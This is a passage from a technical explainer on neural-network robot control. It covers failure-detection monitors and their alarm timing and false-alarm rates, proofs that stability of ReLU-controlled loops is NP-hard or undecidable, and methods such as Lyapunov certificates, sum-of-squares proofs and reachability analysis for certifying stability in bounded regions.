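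In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to make the activations readable. Their monitor, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the named condition holds almost every time the feature is active, including on runs not used to choose the name. The alarm score is a weighted sum of features, so an engineer can see which ones raised it. In one failure, the policy was about to close the gripper while the feature for being near the bowl was still inactive.

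For π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and raised a false alarm in 6%. The written explanations were less reliable, giving the right type of failure for OpenVLA in only 15 of 48 cases.

### A second model that watches progress

A robot can also move smoothly and consistently without making progress on its task. STAC would have little to detect in such a run, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to check for progress. In principle, this model could also compare the scene with the instruction and catch the robot that carries the wrong object.

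The drawback of vision-language models is delay. The FIPER paper argues that they raise an alarm only once the error is visible, and Xu and colleagues left the vision-language model out of their comparison to keep the monitor fast. Even STAC took 1.45 seconds per decision in their tests because it draws 256 plans for each one, while their own score took about 0.04 seconds. A vision-language model therefore suits slow tasks where the robot can still undo an error, such as putting an object in the wrong place, but it would be little help to a drone that is losing its balance.

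### How early the alarms come

Researchers measure timing in different ways, so the results do not give a ranking:

| Monitor | What it reads | Learns from failed runs | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Input novelty and spread of plans | No | On average after 30% of the longest allowed run |
| FAIL-Detect | Mainly input novelty | No | Usually before an average successful run ends; in the examples shown, as the object slips or the fold fails |
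| STAC, from Sentinel | Consistency of plans | No | In FAIL-Detect's simulations, after an average successful run has ended |
| SAFE | Activations | Yes | In simulation, possibly before the moment a person marked as the failure; in robot examples, after the policy froze or the object slipped |
| ActProbe | Actions, time and task description | Yes | AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 from the first quarter of the run |
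| SafeContract | Actions | No | Not measured |
| MIND | Activations | Yes | For π0.5 in simulation, a median of 10 steps after the failure began |

An alarm that fires 30% of the way through a run is too late if the robot dropped the glass at 20%. Ahmed and colleagues give a more useful measure by timing alarms against the start of each failure. They define the start as the moment the robot dropped the object or the time by which most successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came first. On OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the alarms from one version of MIND came before the failure started. MIND fired 10 to 28 steps after the start, compared with 49 to 158 for a rule that flagged any run lasting longer than 95% of successful ones. MIND therefore does more than measure elapsed time, but it mostly detects failures that have already started.

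On a physical arm that placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Since operators stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, the median alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. The main version's results on this arm were too uncertain to show that it did better than chance.

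Whether an alarm at that moment is early enough depends on the machine. A stationary arm that has missed its grasp can stop and try again. For an unstable plant, the engineer has to find the last state from which a backup controller could still recover, as at step 2 of the example, and check whether the alarms in recorded failures came before the plant reached it. Those alarm times must include the time the monitor takes to compute its score.

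### How many alarms are false

Suppose that 5% of runs fail and a monitor catches 95% of the failures, with false alarms in 5% of the successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches on average 47.5 of the 50 failures and flags 47.5 of the 950 successful runs, so half of its alarms are false. If only 1% of runs fail, 84% of its alarms are false.

Tests of monitors usually contain far more failures than normal use, which makes the alarms look more trustworthy. Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated objects so that about 30% of π0.5's simulated attempts would fail. MIND caught 99% of failures and flagged 3% of successes, so at that failure rate about 93% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% of attempts failed, 63% would be correct. FIPER's best setting caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes, so at the same 5% failure rate only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

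Suppose 5% of runs fail and a monitor catches 95% of those failures. For nine in ten of its alarms to be correct, it can flag at most one in 180 successful runs. Conformal calibration can guarantee a rate that low only with at least 179 successful runs, all from the conditions in which the robot will work. A less reliable alarm can still be useful if the response causes little disruption, such as slowing an arm for a second. If each alarm stops a production line, operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch them off, and then miss the next failure.

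## Why no formula or algorithm settles stability for every network

Tests cover only the runs that somebody tries, and alarms can come too late. A proof of stability would cover every starting state. For a linear loop, checking the eigenvalues is enough to determine stability. Engineers would like a similar check that takes a plant and a network's weights and returns yes or no.

People who say that no test settles stability for every network may mean that there is no closed formula, a fixed expression into which the engineer puts the weights. They may mean that there is no fast algorithm, so the computing time becomes impractically long as the problem grows. Or they may mean that no algorithm can settle every case, even with unlimited time.

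The lack of a formula matters least. No general formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the eigenvalues of a 5-by-5 matrix, yet a computer calculates them accurately in a fraction of a second. The two stronger claims are theorems, but each holds for a particular class of loops, which may not include the one an engineer is working with.

### Counting the pieces

In a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, each neuron switches on at a flat boundary, and these boundaries cut the input space into pieces. Within each piece the same neurons are active, so the network is a single linear function plus a constant. If the plant is linear, the closed loop is also a linear function plus a constant within each piece.

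With n neurons and d inputs, one layer makes at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For 64 neurons and 4 inputs that is

1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121.

Almost any choice of weights and biases produces this number of pieces over the whole input space, but only some of them cross the region where the plant operates.

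Adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces. The two-neuron layer 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Passing its output through a second copy of the layer gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in all, produce 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues proved in 2014 that the maximum also grows exponentially with depth when there are more inputs. By their formula, two layers of 64 neurons on 4 inputs can produce at least 44 billion pieces.

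Hanin and Rolnick argued in 2019 that ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than these figures. In networks with random weights, the average number of pieces grows no faster than the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For 128 neurons and 4 inputs, that power is about 270 million. In their experiments, the count stayed at this order during training.

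Their reply removes most of the effect of depth but does not reduce the count for a single layer, which random weights already reach. A computer can find the eigenvalues of the 4-by-4 matrices for all 679,121 pieces in minutes at most, but those eigenvalues would not settle whether the loop is stable, even if there were only two pieces.

### Two stable pieces, one unstable loop

Consider another invented plant, with two state variables, controlled by a single neuron:

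x₁⁺ = −0.3x₁ + x₂ + u and x₂⁺ = −0.9x₁, with u = −1.3·ReLU(x₁).

The closed loop is therefore

x₁⁺ = −0.3x₁ − 1.3·ReLU(x₁) + x₂
x₂⁺ = −0.9x₁.

Its two pieces meet at x₁ = 0. For positive x₁ the first equation becomes x₁⁺ = −1.6x₁ + x₂, and for negative x₁ it is x₁⁺ = −0.3x₁ + x₂. The matrix of each piece has two complex eigenvalues with an absolute value of √0.9, or 0.949. Either piece would make a stable loop if it covered the whole plane. Together they do this:

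| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Distance from target | Piece that acts next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.384 | 1.071 | x₁ positive |
| 1 | −1.216 | −0.900 | 1.513 | x₁ negative |
| 2 | −0.535 | 1.094 | 1.218 | x₁ negative |
| 3 | 1.255 | 0.482 | 1.344 | x₁ positive |

After three steps, the state points in almost the same direction as at the start but is about 1.255 times as far from the target. The neuron has no bias, so scaling the state scales the next state by the same factor, and the pattern repeats. After 30 steps, the state is almost ten times as far away as it was at the start. The distance grows at the same rate if the state starts a thousand times closer, so the target is unstable.

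Eigenvalues describe the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in absolute value can still lengthen some states for a step or two before it shrinks them. Here the first step lengthens the state by 41%, the second shortens it by 19% and the third lengthens it by 10%. By then x₁ is positive again, so the piece that caused the 41% increase applies again.

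Simpson (2016), in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, studied loops like this one, in which a kink runs through the resting point. Such a loop can pass the eigenvalue test and be unstable, or fail it and be stable. It can be stable even when both of its pieces expand areas, although each piece would be unstable alone. Simpson describes it as an open question, even with two state variables, how to tell from the two sets of eigenvalues whether the loop has a local attractor, which is a state or set of states that draws in nearby runs.

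Tracking the state's direction and length separately does work. If D is the factor by which one step changes the length of the state, the length after many steps is the initial length times the product of these factors. The run approaches the target if the average of ln D along it is negative. In the example, the average over the three steps is about +0.076, so the length grows over those steps. This calculation requires knowing which directions the loop visits and how often, which cannot be determined from the eigenvalues of the pieces alone.

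Simulated runs can also make an unstable target look stable. Simpson found loops in which almost every starting state converges to the target even though the target is unstable. A random start would converge with probability 1, yet some starts arbitrarily close to the target would not stay close.

### What is hard about a single pass

Before asking about stability, an engineer may want to check a property of the network alone, without the plant or the passage of time, such as whether any state with |x| ≤ 1 produces a command above 5. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit Katz and colleagues with proving that this kind of check is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities define the inputs and outputs. They add that Sälzer and Lange later repaired faults in the proof, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

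A problem is NP-complete if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a hint, and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. Here the hint is a list of which neurons are active, since the network is a linear function once those are fixed. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

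A single layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, combinations of active and inactive neurons. With 4 inputs, the layer has at most 679,121 pieces, so most combinations never occur, and a program can check the rest one by one. The theorem describes how the work grows in the worst case as networks get larger. For a small policy that uses a few joint angles and speeds, an exact check may be quite practical.

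### Where the single-neuron result comes from

Detailleur and colleagues state that deciding stability is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for a loop whose network has one neuron. The result goes back to Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, who proved it for loops of the form

x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx)A₁)x.

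Here A₀ and A₁ are matrices, c is a vector, and ν is the neuron's response function, which must not be constant and must stay between its limits at minus and plus infinity. Both a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and a switch between −1 and 1 meet these conditions.

This result is narrower than the short statement suggests. The neuron's output multiplies the state, whereas in a linear plant the command is added to it. The proof also uses an activation function with finite limits on both sides, and ReLU has no upper limit. The result therefore does not cover a linear plant with one ReLU neuron, such as the example above, though it does cover a linear plant whose controller switches between two linear feedback laws, a type of controller unrelated to machine learning.

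Blondel and Tsitsiklis illustrate the difficulty with two numbers, v and y. At each step v halves, while y falls by v/2 if it is zero or positive and rises by v/2 if it is negative. If v starts at 1, any sequence of signs for y can arise from some starting value of y between −1 and 1. The sign of y determines which of two matrices multiplies the rest of the state at each step. The loop is stable only if every possible sequence of the two matrices shrinks the rest of the state to zero, and there are over a billion possible sequences for 30 steps.

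Their proof uses the same idea to turn a logic puzzle into a control loop. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of n yes-or-no variables meets all m conditions, each involving three of the variables. Part of the state stores a candidate assignment as a row of plus and minus signs. The row shifts by one place at each step, so the neuron receives one sign at a time and selects a matrix for each.

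Over n + 2 steps, the selected matrices can multiply the other part of the state by m if the puzzle has a solution, and by at most m − 1 if it has none. Scaling the matrices down slightly lets the state grow in the first case and makes it decay in the second. The loop is then unstable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast stability test would also be a fast way to determine whether the puzzle has one.

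For a puzzle with n variables and m conditions, the construction needs (n + 1)(m + 1) + n + 2 state variables, or 1,723 when there are 20 variables and 80 conditions. All the complexity is in the plant. The theorem gives no reason to think that one neuron makes a plant with 12 state variables hard to analyse. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide stability for these loops.

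### Korda's proof that no algorithm exists

For larger networks the answer is known. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for a linear plant with a ReLU controller,

x⁺ = Ax + Bψ(x),

where ψ is the network. "Global" means that the loop must return to the target from every starting state. "Undecidable" means that no computer program can take any such A, B and network weights, all given as fractions, and always finish with the right answer.

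The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem about saturation. The function sat(z) equals z between −1 and 1 and otherwise stops at the nearer limit, as an actuator does. Two ReLU neurons reproduce it exactly:

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

At z = 0.5 this gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, at z = 3 it gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and at z = −3 it gives 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.

Korda then sets A to zero and B to the identity matrix, so the plant's next state is the command. With the right weights, the loop becomes x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat acts on each variable separately and D can be any square matrix of rational numbers. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) proved in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* that no program can decide global stability for all loops of this form. A program that could decide it for all loops with ReLU controllers would also decide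 it for these, so no such program can exist.

When A = 0, the plant's next state depends only on the command, which is not true of any real machine. But the proof also works for any other A if the plant has as many independent commands as state variables. B then has an inverse, and the network can output B⁻¹(sat(Dx) − Ax), which cancels the Ax term and leaves the same loop. Most machines have fewer commands than state variables, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. A robot arm, for example, has one torque but two state variables per joint.

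### How a saturated loop can compute

Blondel and colleagues show that a loop of this kind can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They store the tape to the left and right of the reading position in the digits of two numbers. If the symbols are 0 and 1, the numbers are in base 4 and use only the digits 0 and 2. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes

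2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125.

To move the tape by one place, the loop multiplies this number by 4 and subtracts the leading 2. The result, 0.125, is the code for 0, 1. Each step of the computer becomes multiplication and addition, with a different rule for each leading digit. Because the code skips the digits 1 and 3, the numbers that stand for different symbols have gaps between them, and a continuous function can switch rules inside a gap.

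Another variable acts as a flag that stays at 1 while the computation continues. When the computation halts, the flag drops to zero, and then all the other variables do too. The loop therefore returns to zero from every starting state exactly when the Turing machine halts from every possible configuration of its tape and internal state. Hooper proved in 1966 that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it halts from all configurations.

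The theorem shows that global stability, where the state returns to the target from every starting point, is undecidable. Local stability can still be determined from the eigenvalues of D, because no variable saturates near the target, so x⁺ = sat(Dx) reduces to x⁺ = Dx there.

A program can also confirm every loop that is globally stable. It first checks the eigenvalues of D. It then takes the cube of all states with variables between −1 and 1 and computes where the loop sends this cube after each step. If the whole image ever lies strictly inside the cube, no variable will saturate again, and the eigenvalues guarantee convergence. For a globally stable loop, this always happens eventually. If the eigenvalues pass the check but some distant starting state never returns, the program runs forever, and the user can never tell this case from one that needs more time.

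No time limit that a program can calculate in advance is long enough for every stable loop. Blondel and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many values of n, some saturated loop with n variables brings every starting state exactly to zero but takes more than 2ⁿ steps from some of them. The same is true with any other computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ. By contrast, a linear loop with n variables that brings every starting state exactly to zero does so within n steps.

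Searching for repeating cycles, as Cyranka and colleagues did for the pendulum, does not settle stability for every network either. A program can list all the saturated loops that have a cycle away from zero, but some loops that are not globally stable have no such cycle.

The number of state variables also matters. Blondel and colleagues studied continuous piecewise affine loops, which include every linear plant controlled by a ReLU network. An algorithm can decide global stability for all such loops with one state variable, but no algorithm can for all those with three. The two-variable case was still open when they wrote. The plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u has only one variable, which is why a few lines of algebra were enough to find its escape point. A three-variable plant is small by engineering standards, but the impossibility proof needs networks with no limit on their number of pieces.

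### A network that executes a program

Schilling and Zimmermann's construction makes the link between networks and computation easier to follow. It concerns reachability (whether a loop ever enters a given set of states, such as collisions) and proves nothing about stability.

The proof starts from a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is already zero, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop the machine. No program can decide for every such machine whether it will stop.

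The state of the loop is (p, c, d), where p is the current line and c and d are the counters. The plant only copies the network's output into the next state, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. For every line ℓ, a group of neurons produces a signal a that is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for any other whole number. One way to do this is

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1).

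The signal then switches the instruction on. For counter c, formulas such as these are enough:

| Instruction on line ℓ | Next line | Next value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c | p + a | c + a |
| Subtract 1 from c | p + a | ReLU(c − a) |
| Go to line m if c = 0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c) | c |

When a = 0, each row returns p and c unchanged. The groups for all the lines work in parallel, and only the current line's group changes anything. The last layer adds their outputs and subtracts the extra copies of the input.

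In a three-line program, line 0 adds 1 to c, line 1 goes back to line 0 if d = 0, and line 2 stops. From the state (p, c, d) = (1, 1, 0), the group for line 0 returns (1, 1, 0) and the group for line 1 returns (0, 1, 0). Their sum is (1, 2, 0), and subtracting one copy of the input leaves (0, 1, 0), which is the correct next state. From (0, 0, 0), the program alternates between lines 0 and 1, so c grows without limit and p never reaches 2.

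This program clearly never stops, but a test that worked for every network would have to determine correctly whether any given program stops, which is impossible. This holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Longer programs need wider layers but not more of them. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs may grow, by placing the six layers side by side and running the loop seven times for each instruction.

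As with the saturated loops, a program can confirm one of the two answers, here that the loop reaches the forbidden set. If the loop starts from a single state, simulation will eventually show this if it happens, but otherwise it will run forever. An engineer checking for collisions would prefer a procedure that always finishes when the system is safe.

### How much of this applies to a real machine

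Both constructions depend on exact numbers. The counters must be able to grow without limit, and the Turing machine's tape needs unlimited digits. On a real machine, joints have end stops, and sensor noise makes all but the first few digits of a measurement unreliable.

If a computer stores the whole loop, including a simulated plant, in 64-bit numbers, three state variables have at most 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Stability is then decidable, because a program could in principle follow each combination until a state repeats, but no computer could finish the job. For an engineer, the size of the problem is therefore probably the more serious obstacle, and undecidability mainly shows that no clever general method will remove it.

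### Whether expressiveness is to blame

Networks are arguably too flexible for a general stability test to exist. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) cites a proof that deep ReLU networks can represent any piecewise affine control policy exactly. Some of these policies carry out computations, as the counter machine does, so networks can too. A stability test for all networks would have to predict how all these computations end, which no algorithm can do.

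The argument is sound, but it also applies to controllers that are not neural networks. The loop x⁺ = sat(Dx) also arises when an ordinary linear controller, u = Dx, acts on the plant x⁺ = u through actuators with limits. So no general test for global stability is possible even for linear controllers with limited actuators, which engineers were using long before deep learning. Schilling and Zimmermann mention that they also built a counter machine from a decision tree, which chooses its action by comparing variables with fixed thresholds. They also note that reachability is undecidable for some complicated plants even without a controller.

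A network probably makes the difficulty harder to avoid. With a linear controller on a linear plant, the only kinks are at the actuator limits, and engineers can often keep the machine away from those limits and use eigenvalues to check stability. A ReLU network can have kinks anywhere in the working region, including at the target, so the eigenvalue test may fail where engineers usually apply it.

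Undecidability is also a property of a whole class of loops, so it rules out a single method that works for every network but doesn't determine what people can prove about a given one. Restricting the class can make a simple test possible. For example, Blondel and colleagues show that when D is symmetric, x⁺ = sat(Dx) is globally stable exactly when all the eigenvalues of D are below 1 in absolute value. Korda's own paper contains a method that proves stability for particular networks. If the method finds no proof, the loop may be stable or unstable, and because the general problem is undecidable, no program can calculate in advance how large a search would be enough.

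### Changing the question

Engineers rarely need stability from every state, but limiting the starting states to a bounded region does not by itself make the problem decidable. The loop x⁺ = sat(Dx) puts every variable between −1 and 1 after one step, so all starts in that cube return to zero exactly when all starts anywhere do. Deciding stability from the cube is therefore also undecidable.

The problem is easier over a limited number of steps. A ReLU network turns a flat-sided set of states into finitely many flat-sided sets, and so does a linear plant. A program can therefore compute every state the loop can reach within 20 steps and check whether any is dangerous. The computation may still be enormous, because a loop with two linear pieces can have up to 2²⁰ (about a million) after 20 steps.

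Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, study such a question for a version of ACAS Xu that uses 45 networks. Another aircraft appears 8,000 feet away at the same altitude and flies straight, while the controller chooses one of five turning commands every second. They ask whether the two aircraft can come within 500 feet of each other in the next 20 seconds, by which time the encounter should be over.

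Because the aircraft follow curved paths in continuous time, the method computes sets that are certain to contain every reachable state but may also include unreachable ones. If these sets never touch the collision zone, the system is safe for the whole 20 seconds. If they do, the danger may be real or may come only from the unreachable states, so the result is inconclusive. The time limit matters little for an encounter between aircraft, because the encounter ends. For a policy that must hold an aircraft level for hours, a 20-second result would leave most of the flight unchecked.

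Suppose a ReLU network controls a linear plant, and someone proposes a Lyapunov function V for the loop, such as a polynomial. An algorithm can always determine, though perhaps slowly, whether V decreases at every state in a given region other than the target. But no algorithm can, for every loop, either find such a function or establish that none exists.

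## Proving stability for one network in a bounded region

No algorithm can decide stability for every network, but an engineer usually needs an answer for only one network, with one plant model, in the region where the machine will work. To prove stability there, the engineer looks for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, whose properties a computer can check for that system throughout the region. The engineer may find the certificate by guessing or by training a second network. The proof is valid either way, as long as the final check is sound.

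### The example's certificate

With s = 0.5, the made-up loop is x⁺ = 0.5x for |x| ≤ 1 and x⁺ = 2x − 1.5 for x > 1, with a mirror image for x < −1. The simplest candidate is V(x) = x², which proved the expert's loop stable and falls in the same way inside the training range. Beyond x = 1, the fall in V over one step is

x² − (2x − 1.5)² = 3(x − 0.5)(1.5 − x),

which is positive up to x = 1.5, zero there and negative beyond. Apart from the target itself, V therefore falls at every step exactly when |x| is below 1.5. A falling V also means a shrinking |x|, so no run that starts in this region can leave it, and every start with |x| < 1.5 returns to the target.

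The certificate includes states between 1 and 1.5, which the training data did not cover. This is possible because the check uses the network's weights and a model of the plant, not the recordings.

Bounding the ratio of command to state leads to the same region. For |x| ≤ r, with r at least 1, u/x lies between −1 and 0.5 − 1.5/r. Since x⁺/x = 1.5 + u/x, the worst closed-loop gain is

2 − 1.5/r.

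For r = 1.4 the gain is 0.93, so every deviation shrinks by at least 7% per step. The gain reaches 1 at r = 1.5. No certificate exists for the whole line, because a state at exactly 1.5 stays there and V cannot decrease.

The edge of the certified region can also serve as an alarm threshold. In the earlier comparison of monitors, an alarm at |x| ≥ 1.5 would have fired at step 0 of the run from 1.6 and not at all during the run from 1.4. The progress check, the best of the four monitors compared, fired at step 1 of the run from 1.6.

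### Bounding the neurons separately

When the state has several variables, there is no single ratio u/x to bound. A method by Yin, Seiler and Arcak, which Korda contrasts with his own, bounds each neuron instead. A sector bound requires the neuron's response to lie in the wedge between two straight lines through the origin. An integral quadratic constraint applies a similar idea to a whole run by limiting a sum over time of products of a neuron's inputs and outputs.

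The computer then searches for a quadratic function V = xᵀPx that decreases for every response within these limits. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns form matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers handle these problems reliably at moderate sizes, and replacing each neuron with a few simple bounds keeps the problem small.

The price is that the proof must also cover behaviour that the network never shows. The example's policy is

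π(x) = −x + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−x − 1).

For |x| ≤ r, each neuron's output is at most (1 − 1/r)|x|. These sector bounds treat the neurons separately, so they allow both to be active at once, which never happens. If both pushed the state outwards as strongly as the bounds allow, the gain would be 0.5 + 3(1 − 1/r), which reaches 1 at r = 1.2. A proof based on these bounds therefore works only for r < 1.2, although the loop returns to zero from every start with |x| < 1.5.

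### Sum-of-squares proofs

Korda avoids this loss by describing each ReLU exactly. If z is the neuron's input and y its output, then

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation holds only if y is 0 or z, and the inequalities require y to be the larger of the two. If the plant's equations are also polynomials, the whole loop can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities.

The computer then searches for a polynomial V whose decrease it can write as a sum of squares plus suitable multiples of the listed constraints. Squares are never negative, so an expression of this form proves that V falls. The factorisation 3(x − 0.5)(1.5 − x) above is a small proof of a similar kind, since both factors are positive in the region that matters. Finding the coefficients is again a semidefinite programming problem.

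Korda also lets V depend on the neurons' outputs. To see why this helps, take the same plant with a different controller, u = −1.75x − 1.75·ReLU(x). The loop becomes x⁺ = −2x for positive x and x⁺ = −0.25x for negative x. From 1, the state runs −2, 0.5, −1, 0.25, so it halves every two steps. No multiple of x² can prove this, because x² quadruples whenever the state is positive. The function

V = 0.125x² + 0.875·ReLU(x)²

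does prove it. Along the same run its values are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the degree of the polynomials. With 10 state variables, 10 commands and 100 neurons, the proof involves 120 numbers at the present step and 120 at the next. Quadratic polynomials in these 240 variables need a matrix with 241 rows. Polynomials of degree four need one with 29,161, unless the program can exploit some special structure.

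Quadratic polynomials alone were enough to certify every stable loop Korda generated in his tests. But he drew the plants and networks at random using a method that made the loops stable, the plants were linear, and the neurons had no biases. He presents the tests as a proof of concept, and trained networks on real machines may well be harder to certify.

Detailleur and colleagues applied the approach to a bounded region. Their plant has two state variables and an actuator limited to ±1, and no controller can bring it back once the second variable reaches 2. They trained a network with two layers of five ReLU neurons on 62,500 samples from a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. They then adjusted the output layer so that the plant could rest exactly at the target.

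The search starts from a small ellipse around the target, obtained from the loop's linear approximation. It enlarges the region while keeping its shape fixed, then lets the shape change while keeping some of the multipliers fixed, and repeats. The region can only grow between rounds. The search stopped after seven rounds. The final region was smaller than the set of states for which the original controller's optimisation problem has a solution, but it included some states outside that set.

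Functions such as tanh have no exact polynomial description, so the method must use looser bounds for them. Detailleur and colleagues suggest training instead with cx/√(1 + (cx)²), a similar function that also levels off but that polynomials can describe exactly.

### Learning the Lyapunov function

For plants whose equations aren't polynomials, researchers often train a second network to serve as V. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work through Chang and colleagues (2019) and Yang and colleagues (2024). An algorithm trains V, and usually the policy as well, until V falls at the sampled states. It then searches for states where V does not fall and adds these counterexamples to the training data. It repeats these steps until the search finds no more counterexamples, and a verifier then tries to prove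 that none exist.

Many verifiers use branch and bound, which computes with ranges of states and splits a range if the result is inconclusive. In the example, if x lies between 1 and 1.4, the next state lies between 0.5 and 1.3. These ranges overlap, so this calculation does not prove that the state shrinks. After a split at 1.2, the lower half passes because its next state is at most 0.9, which is below the half's lowest state of 1. Two more splits, at 1.3 and 1.35, complete the proof. Closer to 1.5, the pieces would have to be narrower and narrower.

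V does not fall at the target itself, so no range that contains the target can pass. A learned V may also be slightly wrong close to the target. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a small set around the target and prove that every run from the certified region enters this set and stays there, which is weaker than full stability. The excluded set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

An eigenvalue check at the target can close this gap. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network holds an iron ball at a set height in a model with three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region, and the eigenvalues established stability near the target.

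The first stage of Li and colleagues' method relies on a result by Vladimir Zubov. If we raise the state's distance from the target to some power and add it up over a whole run, the total is finite when the run returns to the target quickly enough and infinite when it never returns. After rescaling, the total is 0 at the target and 1 everywhere outside the region of attraction, so a network trained to predict it learns where that region ends. The algorithm trains on states from both sides of the estimated boundary and widens the training region to include states that successful runs pass through. The second stage removes counterexamples.

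On a cart that balances a pole, controllers produced by the first stage alone returned the system to the target in every sampled run, but none passed the formal check. When both stages were used, all the controllers passed. Simulation could not have revealed this difference, because the first-stage runs already succeeded and only V was faulty.

A certificate can also be worthless because of a mistake outside what the verifier checks. Li and colleagues found that the published code of Chang and colleagues forced the command to zero at the target in a path-following task that needs a nonzero command there. The target was therefore not a resting point, and the convergence guarantee failed. Trained controllers released with another method had the same fault, and one gave a command of 0.37 where the plant needed zero.

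Other researchers restrict the form of V to make the check easier. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network for V and checks its linear pieces one by one. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, so checking that V is positive at the corners is enough. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so branch and bound only has to handle the curvature of the closed loop.

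The program lists the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools, but it still has to visit every piece. The paper also proves that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably does not exist.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that make V positive automatically, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. The method could also extend the certified region beyond the training states without retraining the networks. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

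### Following sets of states forward

In reachability analysis, a program follows the whole set of possible states forward, one step at a time, without needing a Lyapunov function. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) covers this method in its survey.

Suppose the example starts somewhere between 1.3 and 1.4. The middle column below gives the exact range after each step. For the last column, the program computes the range of the plant's own growth, 1.5x, and the range of the command separately, and adds them:

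| Step | Exact range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.175 to 0.35 | −0.875 to 1.375 |
| 5 | 0.0875 to 0.175 | −2.31 to 2.94 |

Separate bounds on the state and the command do not account for the command opposing larger states more strongly. Inside the training range, the computed interval therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 at each step, while the true interval halves. After five steps, the computed interval includes states beyond the escape point, so the analysis is inconclusive. Better tools track how the command depends on the state. This takes more computing, and some error still accumulates over long runs.

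The result normally covers a limited time, such as the 20 seconds of the aircraft encounter studied by Clavière and colleagues. It can cover unlimited time if the set of reachable states returns inside an earlier one. In the example, all states with |x| ≤ 1.4 move to |x| ≤ 1.3 in one step, so no run from that set ever leaves it. If someone has already certified a region with a Lyapunov function, a program only has to follow the reachable set until it lies inside that region.

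### How large the verified systems are

The table lists results from the sum-of-squares and learned methods:

| Source | Loop | States | What was established | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korda | Linear plant, one layer of 500 neurons | 10 | Stability from every state | 59 seconds |
| Korda | Linear plant, 30 layers of 20 neurons | 10 | Stability from every state | 16 seconds |
| Korda | Linear plant, 10 neurons | 50 | Stability from every state | 46 seconds |
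| Detailleur and colleagues | Unstable plant with a limited actuator, 12 neurons | 2 | Return from a bounded region | 7 rounds of optimisation |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | Return to near the target from a region of area 2,947 | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | Return to near the target from a region of volume 306 | 21 hours |
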